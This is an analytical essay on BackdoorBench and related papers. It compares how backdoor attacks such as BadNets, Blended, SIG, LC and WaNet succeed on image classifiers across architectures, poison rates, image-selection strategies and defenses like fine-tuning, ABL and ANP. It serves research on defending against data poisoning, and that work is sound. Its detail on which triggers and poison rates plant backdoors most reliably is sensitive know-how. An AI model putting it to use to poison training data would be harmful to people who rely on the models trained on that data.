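*Supplementary Material of BackdoorBench*, by Wu, Chen and colleagues, gives the full 2022 results for CIFAR-10. The table shows ASRs in percent at a 5% poison rate, without a defense. The last row shows each network's clean accuracy without an attack.

| Attack | PreAct-ResNet18 | VGG-19 | MobileNetV3-Large | DenseNet-161 | EfficientNet-B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
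| Blended | 99.6 | 98.0 | 97.3 | 96.6 | 74.8 |
| LC | 99.5 | 43.1 | 95.9 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| LF | 98.0 | 86.0 | 94.5 | 82.6 | 72.1 |
| SIG | 97.1 | 96.8 | 96.2 | 95.2 | 99.1 |
| SSBA | 94.9 | 81.2 | 69.6 | 60.3 | 9.9 |
| Input-aware | 90.2 | 71.7 | 81.4 | 79.4 | 76.5 |
| BadNets | 88.7 | 94.4 | 90.0 | 79.9 | 5.9 |
| WaNet | 85.5 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 36.5 | 6.5 |
| Clean accuracy | 93.9 | 91.4 | 84.4 | 86.8 | 64.7 |

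Wu and colleagues single out EfficientNet-B3, where BadNets, LC, SSBA and WaNet all fail to plant a backdoor, and contrast it with PreAct-ResNet18, which is easy to attack. But PreAct-ResNet18 is arguably the unusual one, since it is the only network on which all eight attacks work and the only one on which WaNet gets above 40%.

Kendall's tau between the attack ranking on PreAct-ResNet18 and the rankings on the other networks is 0.64 for MobileNetV3, 0.36 for VGG-19, 0.29 for DenseNet and 0.14 for EfficientNet. LC causes a good part of the disagreement, since it ranges from 4% to 99.5% across networks. Without LC, the remaining seven attacks rank in the same order on MobileNetV3 as on DenseNet.

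The top of the table is fairly stable. Blended comes first on four networks and SIG on the fifth, and both spread a faint pattern over the whole picture. The lower ranks change more. SSBA leads BadNets by 6 points on PreAct-ResNet18 but trails it by 13 on VGG-19 and by about 20 on both MobileNetV3 and DenseNet. A researcher who tested only on PreAct-ResNet18 would miss that SSBA's nearly invisible trigger is much less effective than BadNets' white square on those other three networks.

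### Is poor training the reason?

Wu and colleagues trained every network from scratch with the same basic recipe and no augmentation, which they say explains some of the low clean accuracies. EfficientNet-B3 reached only 64.69%, against 93.90% for PreAct-ResNet18. A network with such low clean accuracy may also be too poorly trained to learn a small white square trigger, in which case the failed attacks would reflect the recipe more than the architecture.

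The robust accuracies fit this idea for BadNets. EfficientNet still classifies 63.9% of the pictures with the square correctly, so the square has practically no effect. LC fails differently, because its trigger evidently disrupts the network without steering it to the target class. Only 4.2% of pictures with the LC trigger go to the target class, but the network classifies just 47.2% correctly, so almost half end up in other wrong classes.

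Other results in the same tables count against poor training as a general explanation. On EfficientNet, the model WaNet attacked has the highest clean accuracy of the eight (75.4%) but an ASR of 6.5%. The model SIG attacked has a clean accuracy of 58.5% and an ASR of 99.1%. (WaNet's model beats the unattacked baseline, probably because WaNet controls training and uses a different learning-rate schedule.) VGG-19 learned CIFAR-10 well, yet WaNet fails on it and LC succeeds less than half the time. DenseNet has a higher clean accuracy than MobileNetV3, but LC's ASR is 13.7% on DenseNet and 95.9% on MobileNetV3.

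DBD, a defense meant to keep backdoors out, trains the network first without labels and then on the labeled classes. On EfficientNet at 5% poison, it raised SSBA's ASR from 9.9% to 94.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 55.0% to 51.9%. At 10% poison, it raised BadNets' ASR from 9.5% to 94.3%. So a poorly fitted EfficientNet can learn both backdoors. The low ASRs without DBD came from some combination of this network and the standard recipe, and they don't show that EfficientNet resists backdoors in general.

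PreAct-ResNet18 may be so easy to attack partly because of the code the suite uses for it. That code comes from WaNet's inventors, and WaNet works far better on this network than on any other. Wu and colleagues also took each attack's settings from its original paper where they could. Otherwise they searched for settings that reproduced the published results on the same or a similar network, then used those settings on every other network. An attack may therefore do best on the kind of network its inventors used.

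The other four networks are the standard versions from torchvision, a software library whose networks are mostly designed for pictures of about 224 by 224 pixels. Three of them (MobileNetV3, DenseNet and EfficientNet) halve the picture's resolution in the first layer, which could easily erase a slight warp or faint noise from a 32-by-32-pixel picture. This can't fully explain WaNet's failures, because WaNet also fails on VGG-19, which keeps the full resolution in its first layers.

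### The network also affects how much poison an attack needs

When the poison rate rises from 5% to 10%, WaNet goes from 4.0% to 88.9% on VGG-19. It reaches 89.7% on PreAct-ResNet18 at the higher rate, so the gap between the two networks shrinks from 82 points to less than one. LC rises from 43.1% to 97.5% on VGG-19 and from 13.7% to 78.1% on DenseNet. On EfficientNet, however, BadNets, LC and WaNet all stay below 10%.

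At a 1% poison rate, the networks divide differently. BadNets succeeds 84.0% of the time on VGG-19 and 74.7% on PreAct-ResNet18, but only 16.3% on DenseNet and 3.3% on MobileNetV3. At 5%, it succeeds on MobileNetV3 90% of the time, so the low result at 1% doesn't show that the network is robust to BadNets.

ASR often climbs steeply over a narrow range of poison rates, and that range differs between networks. A comparison at a single rate therefore mostly reflects which attacks have passed that range on each network. The 82-point gap for WaNet may mean only that VGG-19 needs up to twice as many poisoned images.

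Defenses add to the differences between architectures. When the victim fine-tunes models trained at a 5% poison rate on a small set of clean images, Blended keeps an ASR of 98.8% on PreAct-ResNet18 but only 23.5% on MobileNetV3. BadNets drops to 4.5% on PreAct-ResNet18, the lowest of the eight attacks, but keeps 50.6% on VGG-19, where it ranks fifth.

### Do residual connections amplify backdoors?

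In the 2024 edition, Wu and colleagues compare five attacks on PreAct-ResNet18, VGG19-BN and ConvNeXt-tiny. The 2022 edition did not include VGG19-BN, which is VGG-19 with batch normalization. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows design choices from vision transformers. Blended has a similar ASR on all three networks. BadNets is strong on all three and strongest on VGG19-BN, while SSBA, WaNet and BppAttack generally do worse on VGG19-BN than on the other two.

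(The paper calls these last three attacks "dynamic", but its own overview of the attacks lists only SSBA's trigger as dynamic and those of WaNet and BppAttack as static. What the three do share is that they are sample-specific.)

The 2022 figures show the same pattern on VGG-19 for the four attacks that both editions include, so batch normalization is probably not the cause. Wu and colleagues suspect residual connections, which add a block's input to its output and so let a signal pass through the block largely intact. PreAct-ResNet18 and ConvNeXt have these connections, but VGG does not. If an early layer picks up a weak trace of the trigger, the connections might carry it to the end of the network, whereas VGG would lose it.

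To look inside the networks, Wu and colleagues devised the backdoor activation ratio (BAR), which they calculate for one layer at a time:

1. Run a set of pictures through the backdoored network, half of them clean and half with the trigger.
2. For each neuron in the layer, record how strongly it responds to each picture.
3. Pick the k pictures that produce the neuron's strongest responses, and work out what share of them carry the trigger.
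4. Take the highest share that any neuron in the layer achieves.

If there are 1,000 pictures, k is 50, and 48 of the 50 pictures that most excite the best neuron carry the trigger, the layer's BAR is 48 ÷ 50 = 0.96. The layer then contains at least one neuron that works almost like a trigger detector. A neuron unrelated to the trigger would score about 0.5, but a layer of 512 such neurons would score around 0.7 by luck, because the BAR is the score of the best neuron alone. Wide layers therefore have a slightly higher baseline BAR than narrow ones, which matters when comparing architectures.

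Wu and colleagues plotted the BAR for each layer at a poison rate of 1%. The area under the curve closely tracks the ASR across the three networks. The curves are much more stable on the other two networks than on VGG19-BN, where they vary a lot between attacks and datasets and sometimes stay low even in the last layers.

This helps show where in a network the trigger becomes recognizable, but it is weak evidence about why an attack fails. When an attack fails, the network has probably not formed a strong trigger detector, so BAR would be low whatever the reason for the failure. BAR and ASR would therefore agree about as closely even if residual connections played no part.

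The 2022 results allow a rough test of whether shortcuts make a network vulnerable to SSBA. MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet-B3 also have residual connections, and DenseNet has another kind of shortcut that passes the output of earlier layers forward. If shortcuts were the cause, these three should be easier to attack than VGG-19. At a poison rate of 1%, SSBA reaches 73.4% on PreAct-ResNet18, 11.0% on VGG-19, 9.7% on MobileNetV3, 6.6% on DenseNet and 4.5% on EfficientNet. WaNet reaches 12.6% on PreAct-ResNet18 and stays below 3% on all the others. Shortcuts are clearly not enough by themselves. If they amplified backdoor signals in general, they should also have helped BadNets, but BadNets does better on VGG than on PreAct-ResNet18 in both editions.

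VGG19-BN differs from the other two networks in many ways besides the missing shortcuts, including its final layers and how it reduces the image's resolution. Pretraining may also differ, because ConvNeXt-tiny probably started from ImageNet weights. Its clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet is 66.1%, compared with 57.8% for PreAct-ResNet18 and 44.9% for VGG19-BN, and a modern network trained from scratch on so few images would be unlikely to do so well. Wu and colleagues call their observations preliminary. To isolate the effect of the shortcuts, someone would have to remove them from PreAct-ResNet18, train it the same way and attack it again.

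Another possibility is that the networks differ in the kind of pattern they pick up most easily. The supplementary material varies the size of the BadNets square and the frequency of the SIG stripes, apparently at a poison rate of 10%. A low frequency means a few broad, smooth stripes. These are the ASRs in percent on CIFAR-10:

| Trigger | PreAct-ResNet18 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets, 1 pixel | 64.6 | 76.4 |
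| BadNets, 2 by 2 | 90.2 | 93.8 |
| BadNets, 3 by 3 | 95.0 | 95.8 |
| SIG, frequency 1 | 48.3 | 41.6 |
| SIG, frequency 2 | 83.2 | 74.9 |
| SIG, frequency 4 | 97.2 | 98.0 |
| SIG, frequency 5 | 97.2 | 99.5 |

Tiny squares and narrow stripes work better as triggers on VGG-19, and broad stripes work better on PreAct-ResNet18. That would explain why BadNets does well on VGG and a gentle warp does badly. But the advantage of tiny squares on VGG-19 doesn't carry over to the GTSRB traffic signs, where a one-pixel BadNets trigger has an ASR of 92.3% on PreAct-ResNet18 and 89.0% on VGG-19.

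### Attacks that depend on one network

Some attacks depend on a particular architecture by design. In the hidden trigger backdoor, the attacker slightly alters pictures of the target class until a chosen network represents them like pictures of another class with the trigger added. If the victim trains a different network, that network may not represent the two kinds of picture similarly. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the attack's success rate fell from 69% on the original AlexNet variant to as low as 18% on a ResNet-18.

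LC may have the same weakness. BackdoorBench's version also uses a clean network that the attacker trained beforehand to make its poisoned pictures. When the victim's network is different, the distortions in those pictures may no longer hide the original object, so LC would have the usual problem of clean-label attacks. This could be why LC varies more between architectures than any other attack in the 2022 table. It doesn't explain why LC works so well on MobileNetV3, and nobody seems to have tested the idea on these networks.

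Abad and colleagues conclude that AlexNet is more robust to data poisoning than ResNet, VGG and GoogLeNet, but the hidden trigger backdoor did much better on an AlexNet variant than on a ResNet. Both findings can be true. Abad and colleagues assume the attacker doesn't know which network the victim uses, and most of their models contain a BadNets patch, which the attacker makes without any network. The hidden trigger attack did best when the attacker could plan for AlexNet.

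AlexNet's coarse first layer may partly explain its robustness. Its filters cover 11 by 11 pixels and move four pixels at a time. Abad and colleagues enlarged the MNIST digits to 64 by 64 pixels, so a patch with sides 4% of the image's width was less than three pixels wide, and an 8% patch was about five. This explanation fits the jump in AlexNet's ASR once the patch reached 8%. The victim also froze most of the pretrained network, so the first layer would not have adapted to a small patch. AlexNet might not show the same robustness if the victim trained it from scratch.

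### Vision transformers

ViT-B/16 cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 tiles of 16 by 16 pixels. It turns each tile into a vector and passes the vectors through a series of attention layers. Each layer updates every tile's vector with information from all the other tiles, using weights computed from the tiles' content. An extra vector, called the class token, collects information in the same way, and the network uses it to classify the image. In a convolutional network, small filters combine only neighboring pixels, so information from distant parts of the image comes together only after many layers.

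Attention could plausibly help either kind of trigger. It can put a lot of weight on one tile, which should help a small patch. It can also pool traces from all 196 tiles from the first layer onward, which should help a pattern that covers the whole picture.

BackdoorBench adds the trigger to the original CIFAR-10 picture and then enlarges it seven times in each direction. The 3 by 3 BadNets square grows to about 21 by 21 pixels, so it fills the tile in the bottom right corner and extends five pixels into the three neighbouring tiles. SIG has six waves across the picture, so each wave is about 37 pixels wide and no tile contains a complete one.

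The supplementary material tests six attacks on ViT-B/16 at a poison rate of 10%. The table sets them beside PreAct-ResNet18 at the same rate:

| Attack | Trigger covers | ASR on PreAct-ResNet18 | ASR on ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | Whole picture | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| LC | Part of the picture | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| SIG | Whole picture | 98.3 | 92.6 |
| Input-aware | Part of the picture | 98.3 | 96.3 |
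| SSBA | Whole picture | 97.9 | 97.6 |
| BadNets | Part of the picture | 95.0 | 94.1 |

On ViT-B/16, SIG falls from third place to last, while no other attack loses more than two points. ViT-B/16 splits the image into tiles, which might explain the drop, since each tile contains less than half a wave of SIG's trigger. Blended and SSBA also cover the whole image and lose almost nothing, so coverage alone isn't the cause. In these figures, neither local nor global triggers are clearly stronger against ViT-B/16.

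However, the test is easy. At 10% poison, every attack in this table also exceeds 90% on VGG-19, which looked resistant to LC at 5%. The six attacks don't include WaNet, whose results vary so much between the convolutional networks.

The comparison also changes more than the architecture. Wu and colleagues started ViT-B/16 from weights pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on the poisoned data, while PreAct-ResNet18 started from scratch and saw the pictures at their original size. The ViT-B/16 in the 2024 edition was probably pretrained as well, since its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is the same to the decimal (96.56%). Its 77.0% on Tiny ImageNet, 19 points more than PreAct-ResNet18, points the same way. (Tiny ImageNet consists of pictures from ImageNet, so pretraining is an especially large help there.)

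*Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing* (2022) has a broader comparison. It covers BadNets and WaNet on two transformers, ViT and DeiT, and on three convolutional networks: VGG11, ResNet18 and Big Transfer (BiT), a large residual network designed for pretraining. These are the results for BadNets on Tiny ImageNet, in percent:

| Network | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
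| ViT | 86.5 | 98.0 |
| BiT | 81.0 | 96.9 |
| ResNet18 | 68.7 | 96.2 |
| DeiT | 87.8 | 95.8 |
| VGG11 | 61.9 | 88.6 |

The two transformers come first and fourth, with ResNet18 and BiT between them. The two-point difference between ViT and ResNet18 is too small to support the idea that attention makes a network much more vulnerable to patches. VGG11 stands out more because the attack did worse on it, whereas on CIFAR-10 BadNets did better on VGG-19 than on any other network. The high clean accuracies suggest that at least some of these networks were pretrained, so the two suites may not be comparable on this point.

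Subramanya (2024) found in *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks* that ViT was the least robust to backdoors of the architectures tested, and ResMLP the most. Both cut the picture into tiles, but ResMLP mixes them using weights that are fixed after training, whereas ViT's attention recalculates the weights for every picture. Tiles alone therefore can't explain ViT's vulnerability, and attention is a more plausible cause. ResMLP also has residual connections, so its robustness is further evidence against the idea that they generally amplify backdoors.

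There is more direct evidence that transformers focus on a local trigger. Subramanya used an interpretation method to find the region that mattered most for the network's answer, then measured its overlap with the trigger as the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. A score of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no overlap. ViT-Base scored 0.47, VGG16 0.19, ResNet18 0.07 and ResNet50 0.039.

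This shows which part of an image a backdoored network focuses on, not how easily the network acquires a backdoor. ResNet18 scored only 0.07 here, yet in the Tiny ImageNet comparison BadNets succeeds about as often on a ResNet18 as on a ViT. Focusing on the trigger can even be a disadvantage for the attacker, because Subramanya's defense covers the highlighted region before the network classifies the image, which lowers ASR by a large margin on transformers. The defense would presumably do much less against Blended, whose trigger covers the whole image.

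*TrojViT* (2022) reports that attacks designed for convolutional networks get both low clean accuracy and low ASR when moved to a ViT without adaptation. BackdoorBench's results contradict this for ordinary data poisoning, since BadNets reaches 94.1% ASR on ViT-B/16 with 94.6% clean accuracy. The claim may still hold for other kinds of attack.

*One Pixel is All I Need* (2024) presents an attack built for ViTs that changes a single pixel, poisons very little of the training data and needs one epoch of training. It reportedly succeeds on every validation image. In TrojanZoo, every attack with a one-pixel trigger failed on the ImageNet subset, although that pixel was partly transparent. These results don't show that ViTs are unusually sensitive to tiny triggers, because a specially designed attack with an opaque pixel might also do well on a convolutional network. Running the same attack on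 a pretrained ConvNeXt would be a fairer test of whether architecture matters here.

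## Does more poisoned data always make an attack stronger?

Without a defense, more poisoned data usually raises an attack's success rate, until the rate nears 100% and has nowhere left to go. At a 10% poison rate most of BackdoorBench's attacks crowd near that ceiling, while at 1% some work well and others hardly work at all. The choice of poison rate therefore decides how far apart the attacks appear, and sometimes which one leads. (Some defenses reverse the trend, so that extra poison hurts the attacker, but all the figures here are for undefended networks.)

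### The curves on CIFAR-10

In BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues found that ASR on PreAct-ResNet18 rises with the poison rate "in most cases". They tested rates of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%, or 50, 250, 500, 2,500 and 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. The 2024 edition has the same result. When they reran the 2022 experiments with five random seeds, the curves kept their shape and the results without a defense varied little between runs.

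Three of the attacks show how differently ASR can respond. These are the ASRs in percent:

| Attack | 1% poison | 5% poison | 10% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 74.7 | 88.7 | 95.0 |
| SSBA | 73.4 | 94.9 | 97.9 |
| WaNet | 12.6 | 85.5 | 89.7 |

WaNet trails BadNets by 62 points at a 1% poison rate but by only 3 at 5%, so someone who tested only at 1% would call WaNet a failure. BadNets leads SSBA by 1.3 points at 1%, which is close to a tie, but SSBA leads by 6.2 points at 5% and by 2.9 at 10%.

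Blended, LC and SIG are already above 97% at a 5% poison rate and gain at most 1.2 points when the rate doubles to 10%. Input-aware starts lower and gains 8.1 points, which moves it above SSBA.

That is the only reversal among these seven attacks between 5% and 10%, and Kendall's tau, adjusted for ties, is 0.85. The order is stable, but Blended, LC, SIG, SSBA and Input-aware span 9.4 points at 5% and only 2.0 points at 10%. The results at 10% still show that WaNet is behind, but they show little about the order of the leading five.

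The results at low poison rates probably understate what a careful attacker could do, because Wu and colleagues kept each attack's settings the same at every rate. An attacker who could alter only 50 images would have good reason to choose a more visible trigger.

### Why a few images may not be enough

BackdoorBench trains networks on batches of 128 images. After each batch, the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights using the gradient, which indicates how to change them to reduce the error. At a 10% poison rate, an average batch contains about 13 poisoned images. At 1% it contains about one, and at 0.1% about one batch in eight contains any.

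Poisoned images have a disproportionate influence on training. Wu and colleagues measured gradients during training with the Blended attack and found that poisoned images produced larger gradients than clean images, and that these gradients pointed in more similar directions. They attribute the similarity to the labels, since all the poisoned images push the network toward the same class while the clean ones push it toward ten. At a poison rate of 0.1%, however, there are too few poisoned images for their combined effect to dominate the updates.

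The network also forgets poisoned images more easily when there are few of them. A forgetting event occurs when the network assigns an image its training label in one epoch (one pass through the data) and a different label in the next. In the 2022 experiments, Wu and colleagues counted these events on CIFAR-10. The network often forgot poisoned images more frequently than clean ones at poison rates of 0.1% and 0.5%, and less frequently at 5% and 10%.

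A stronger trigger has a similar effect to more poison. When Wu and colleagues made the Blended overlay more visible at a fixed poison rate, the network forgot fewer of the poisoned images. A network can therefore learn one attack much better than another at the same poison rate, which would explain why their curves rise at different points.

At higher poison rates, a network also tends to respond to a wider range of triggers, such as a BadNets patch in a new position or a Blended overlay of a different strength. ASR doesn't capture this effect, so an attack may become more flexible even after its ASR has stopped rising.

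### One percent of what?

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether a 1% poison rate is equally effective in small and large training sets. They enlarged the training set and kept the rate at 1%, so the number of poisoned images grew with it. (Their figure's caption says that the poison budget is fixed, but the budget here is the percentage, not the number of images.) The table shows the share of trials in which each of the two backdoor attacks succeeded, in percent:

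| Poisoned images | Training images | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 5.9 | 26.0 |
| 25 | 2,500 | 2.0 | 43.0 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 3.9 | 55.0 |
| 200 | 20,000 | 4.0 | 56.0 |
| 300 | 30,000 | 30.0 | 59.0 |
| 400 | 40,000 | 68.0 | 62.0 |
| 500 | 50,000 | 92.0 | 53.0 |

The hidden trigger backdoor is 52 points ahead with 200 poisoned images and 39 points behind with 500, at the same poison rate. The standard errors are about 5 to 7 points, so the difference at 400 images is within the margin of error, but the differences at 200 and 500 are not.

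This supports their argument that the percentage of poisoned images is a poor measure of an attacker's budget, but it doesn't show that the number of poisoned images would be a good one. In the same experiment, the success rate of convex polytope, a poisoning attack without a trigger, fell from 100% with 5 poisoned images to 26% with 500, although the percentage stayed the same. The size of the clean training set evidently matters as well.

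The victim's training method probably explains part of the pattern. These tests used the setup from each attack's original paper. For the clean-label backdoor, the victim trained a network from scratch, and 500 or 2,500 images are very few for that. For the hidden trigger backdoor, the victim retrained only the last layer of a network already trained on CIFAR-10, so having a small training set mattered less.

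In a second version, Schwarzschild and colleagues gave every attack the same transfer-learning setup and again kept the poison rate at 1%. Neither backdoor attack had a success rate above 10% at any size. The two success rates did not cross, because both were too low to compare meaningfully.

They also ran the more obvious test, which adds poison and leaves the size of the dataset alone. The training set had 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 250 per class, and the victim retrained only the last layer of a network pretrained on CIFAR-100. These are the success rates when the attacker knows the victim's network:

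| Poisoned images | Poison rate | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden trigger backdoor | Feature collision (no trigger) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 5 | 7 | 23 |
| 100 | 4% | 2 | 2 | 59 |
| 250 | 10% | 1 | 10 | 93 |

Feature collision, another attack without a trigger, improves by 70 points. The two backdoor attacks don't improve beyond the margin of error, even though 250 images is as many as a whole class contains. More poison helps only attacks whose poisoned images already have some useful effect on the network under the victim's training procedure.

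A low poison rate can still mean many poisoned images when the dataset is large. Wu and colleagues ran BadNets and Blended on the full 1,000-class ImageNet at only 0.1% poison and report a high ASR for both. With about 1.28 million training images, that rate amounts to about 1,280 poisoned images, compared with 50 on CIFAR-10.

The ImageNet experiments used poison rates of at most 0.1% because at higher rates the poisoned images would far outnumber the clean images of the target class. With 1,000 classes of equal size, 0.1% of the data is equal to one class. On CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, matching the size of a class takes a 10% rate. Relative to class size, BackdoorBench's lowest rate (0.1%) is therefore as high on ImageNet as its highest rate (10%) is on CIFAR-10.

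Wu and colleagues don't apply the same limit to their smaller datasets. At a 10% rate, a dirty-label attack on Tiny ImageNet adds 10,000 triggered pictures to a target class with only 500 real ones. On CIFAR-10 it adds 5,000 to a class of 5,000, so a table that lists both results under 10% groups two quite different situations.

### The limit for clean-label attacks

A clean-label attack can alter only images in the target class, so the size of that class limits the poison rate. The table shows what share of the target class each poison rate requires. GTSRB's classes differ in size, so its row assumes an average-sized class of about 912 images.

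| Dataset | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 5% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| GTSRB | 4% | 21% | 43% | Impossible | Impossible |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 50% | 100% | Impossible | Impossible |
| Tiny ImageNet | 20% | 100% | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

On CIFAR-10 at a 10% poison rate, BackdoorBench reports an ASR of 99.9% for LC and 98.3% for SIG. The target class is airplanes, so every airplane image in the training set is altered in these two experiments.

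A higher poison rate also seems to reduce accuracy on clean images. Wu and colleagues tested a backdoored network, before any defense, on the small set of clean images they use for fine-tuning. Its accuracy was 99% at a 5% poison rate and 92% at 10%, apparently for LC. They treat the drop as a general effect of high poison rates, but it may be specific to clean-label attacks. At 10%, a clean-label attack poisons every airplane in the training set, and a network that misclassified all clean airplanes and nothing else would lose about ten points of accuracy. A dirty-label attack at the same rate takes its images from the other nine classes and leaves most of each class unchanged.

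A seven-point drop would also exceed the three-point limit that Pang and colleagues set for TrojanZoo. By that standard, LC's 99.9% might not qualify for the ranking, although the accuracies were measured on the fine-tuning images rather than the usual test set.

For the other datasets, Wu and colleagues note under one chart that clean-label attacks may not apply at high poison rates. But their total of 8,000 evaluations counts every cell of the grid, including 500 for LC and SIG on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet that can't exist at the stated rate (2 attacks × 5 impossible combinations of dataset and rate × 5 networks × 10 defense options). Either the total includes empty cells, or some runs used less poison than labeled.

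This also reduces the number of complete rankings. Of the 100 undefended settings in the 2022 grid, 25 allow a fair ranking of at most six attacks. If GTSRB's target class is average-sized or smaller, another ten settings have the same limit.

The limit may also explain some of the missing cells in the 2024 grid, which lacks about 4,800 of 16,320 possible cells. If LC and SIG were among the 12 attacks, the impossible poison rates on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet would account for 680 of the missing cells.

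Some researchers avoid the problem by leaving the attack out. *Mellivora Capensis* (2024), a defense paper, tests seven attacks on CIFAR-10 at poison rates of 10%, 15% and 20%. It excludes SIG because a clean-label attack poisons only the target class, which makes up 10% of the training set. That is a sound reason, but a reader who sees only the table might not realize that SIG was left out because of this limit rather than its performance.

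### Which images the attacker poisons

Most experiments pick the images to poison at random. Wu and colleagues compared this with three other strategies, all of which start by training a network on the clean data and recording how confident it is in each class for each training image:

- Least confidence picks the images for which the network gives the true class the lowest probability. A frog that it considers 97% likely to be a cat would be a good candidate.
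- Maximum entropy picks the images for which the probabilities are spread most evenly, such as one with about 10% for each of ten classes.
- Minimum margin picks the images for which the two most likely classes are closest, such as one with 50% for cat and 49% for dog.

One study tested BadNets, Blended, LF and SSBA with a PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. At a poison rate of 1%, random selection and minimum margin generally had a higher attack success rate (ASR) than the other two strategies. At 10%, most of the strategies performed about equally well.

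The images the network finds hardest are not the best ones to poison, and Wu and colleagues don't explain why. These images may be unusual enough for the network to memorize individually, which would leave it less need to learn the trigger. The similar results at 10% are easier to explain, because the attacks are already close to their maximum ASR and choosing better images can add little.

A low poison rate therefore separates the attacks better, but it also makes their ranking depend more on which images the attacker randomly drew. Wu and colleagues say that repeated evaluations with random selection often fluctuate considerably. That is hard to reconcile with the small variation across five seeds in the 2022 edition, unless the larger fluctuations are limited to certain attacks or settings. Either way, the main 2022 results come from a single seed, so BadNets' lead of 1.3 points over SSBA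 at 1% is weak evidence that it is the stronger attack.

### The poison rate in new attack papers

Researchers who propose an attack choose the poison rate for their own comparisons, and they disagree about what counts as low. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) studies an attacker who changes labels but not training images, and tests rates from 2% to 5% with a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10. It calls 2% "extremely small", although that is 1,000 images and twenty times the lowest rate in BackdoorBench.

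The ASR in that paper rises with the poison rate, and clean accuracy falls slightly. At a 2% poison rate, most test images with a trigger added by the attacker fail to activate the backdoor, but images that naturally contain the trigger still have a high chance of activating it. The lowest workable poison rate therefore depends on which triggered images the evaluator counts, even for a single attack on a single network.

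The 2026 DSA paper by Wang, Li and Wong shows how much the poison rate affects the baselines, the older attacks used for comparison. On CIFAR-10 at a 1% poison rate, DSA's attack success rate (ASR) is 87 points higher than BppAttack's. At 5%, BppAttack's ASR is at least 95.4%, so DSA can lead by at most 4.6 points.

Both comparisons are valid. The 1% result shows that DSA needs less poison than BppAttack under that training procedure, and the 5% result shows that an attacker who can poison 2,500 images could use either. Testing several rates, as Wang and colleagues do, lets readers see both findings, whereas the 1% result alone would make BppAttack look useless and the 5% result alone would hide DSA's main advantage.

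Using the same poison rate doesn't guarantee the same difficulty. At 1% on CIFAR-10, BadNets scores 100% in Wang and colleagues' experiments, 15.9 points ahead of SSBA, but 74.7% in BackdoorBench, only 1.3 points ahead. The networks are similar, so the trigger or the training procedure is the more likely cause. A new attack that scored 90% at a 1% rate would beat the BadNets baseline from BackdoorBench but lose to the one from Wang and colleagues.

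Comparisons between attacks are harder to interpret at very low poison rates. At 0.01%, an attacker can poison only five CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of BackdoorBench's minimum. An attack designed for so few images could look far better than baselines tuned for hundreds or thousands. That advantage would be real for an attacker limited to five images, but it wouldn't show which attack is stronger at 1%. The result would also depend heavily on which five images the attacker altered.

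Schwarzschild and colleagues offer one way to judge which poison rates are realistic. They searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class and counted how many of the first 100 results came from the same source. The most common source supplied between 5 images (for frogs) and 14 (for dogs). An attacker who controlled that source could alter roughly 5% to 14% of one class, or 0.5% to 1.4% of a ten-class dataset. In a dataset with 1,000 classes, altering 10% of one class would give a poison rate of only 0.01%.

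This estimate suits an attacker who plants images on the web and relies on the victim to collect them. It doesn't apply to training-controlled attacks such as WaNet and Input-aware, because an attacker who trains the network can poison as many images as they like.

Researchers could also compare the poison rate that each attack needs to reach a given ASR. In BackdoorBench's results for PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, SSBA passes 90% ASR at a poison rate between 1% and 5%, BadNets passes it between 5% and 10%, and WaNet is just short of it at 10%. These ranges are wide because BackdoorBench tests no poison rates between 1% and 5%, where WaNet's ASR rises by 73 points.

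## Why can a higher poison rate weaken an attack once a defense is applied?

Some defenses rely on differences between poisoned and clean images, which can be easier to detect when more images are poisoned. On CIFAR-10 with a PreAct-ResNet18, Wu and colleagues found that the attack success rate after several defenses first rises with the poison rate and then drops sharply. Raising the poison rate from 5% to 10% may therefore make the backdoor easier to remove.

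Wu and colleagues explain the drop with three examples. All three use clean-label attacks, which leaves open whether the explanation also covers dirty-label ones.

### Three defenses that work better at 10%

In fine-tuning, the victim continues to train the suspect network on a small set of clean images, about 2,500 in BackdoorBench's CIFAR-10 experiments. None of these images contains the trigger, so the network may stop responding to it.

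With LC, the network's accuracy on these images before fine-tuning is 99% at a 5% poison rate and 92% at 10%, so fine-tuning has 25 mistakes to correct at 5% and about 200 at 10%. Wu and colleagues recorded how strongly each neuron responds to triggered images before and after fine-tuning, and the responses changed far more at 10% than at 5%.

The ASR curves have a similar shape for three other defenses that include fine-tuning. Fine-pruning (FP) first removes neurons linked to the backdoor, neural attention distillation (NAD) uses a second network to guide the training, and Neural Cleanse (NC) first reconstructs a likely trigger.

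In Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), the defender assumes that a network learns poisoned images faster than clean ones. Early on, the defender isolates the images with the lowest training error, then makes the network unlearn them.

When LC poisoned 5% of the training images, none of the 500 images that ABL isolated were poisoned. A random selection would have included about 25 poisoned images, so the network evidently learned many clean images faster than LC's distorted airplanes. ABL therefore unlearned only clean images, which left the backdoor in place. When LC poisoned 10% of the training images, all 500 isolated images were poisoned.

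(ABL's assumption doesn't hold for every attack. In the 2024 edition, Wu and colleagues found cases where the network learned BadNets images more slowly than clean ones, although the backdoor ended up with a high ASR.)

In Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), the defender makes small, deliberately harmful changes to the network's weights to find the neurons most sensitive to them. Backdoor neurons tend to be unusually sensitive, so the defender removes every neuron whose sensitivity exceeds a set threshold.

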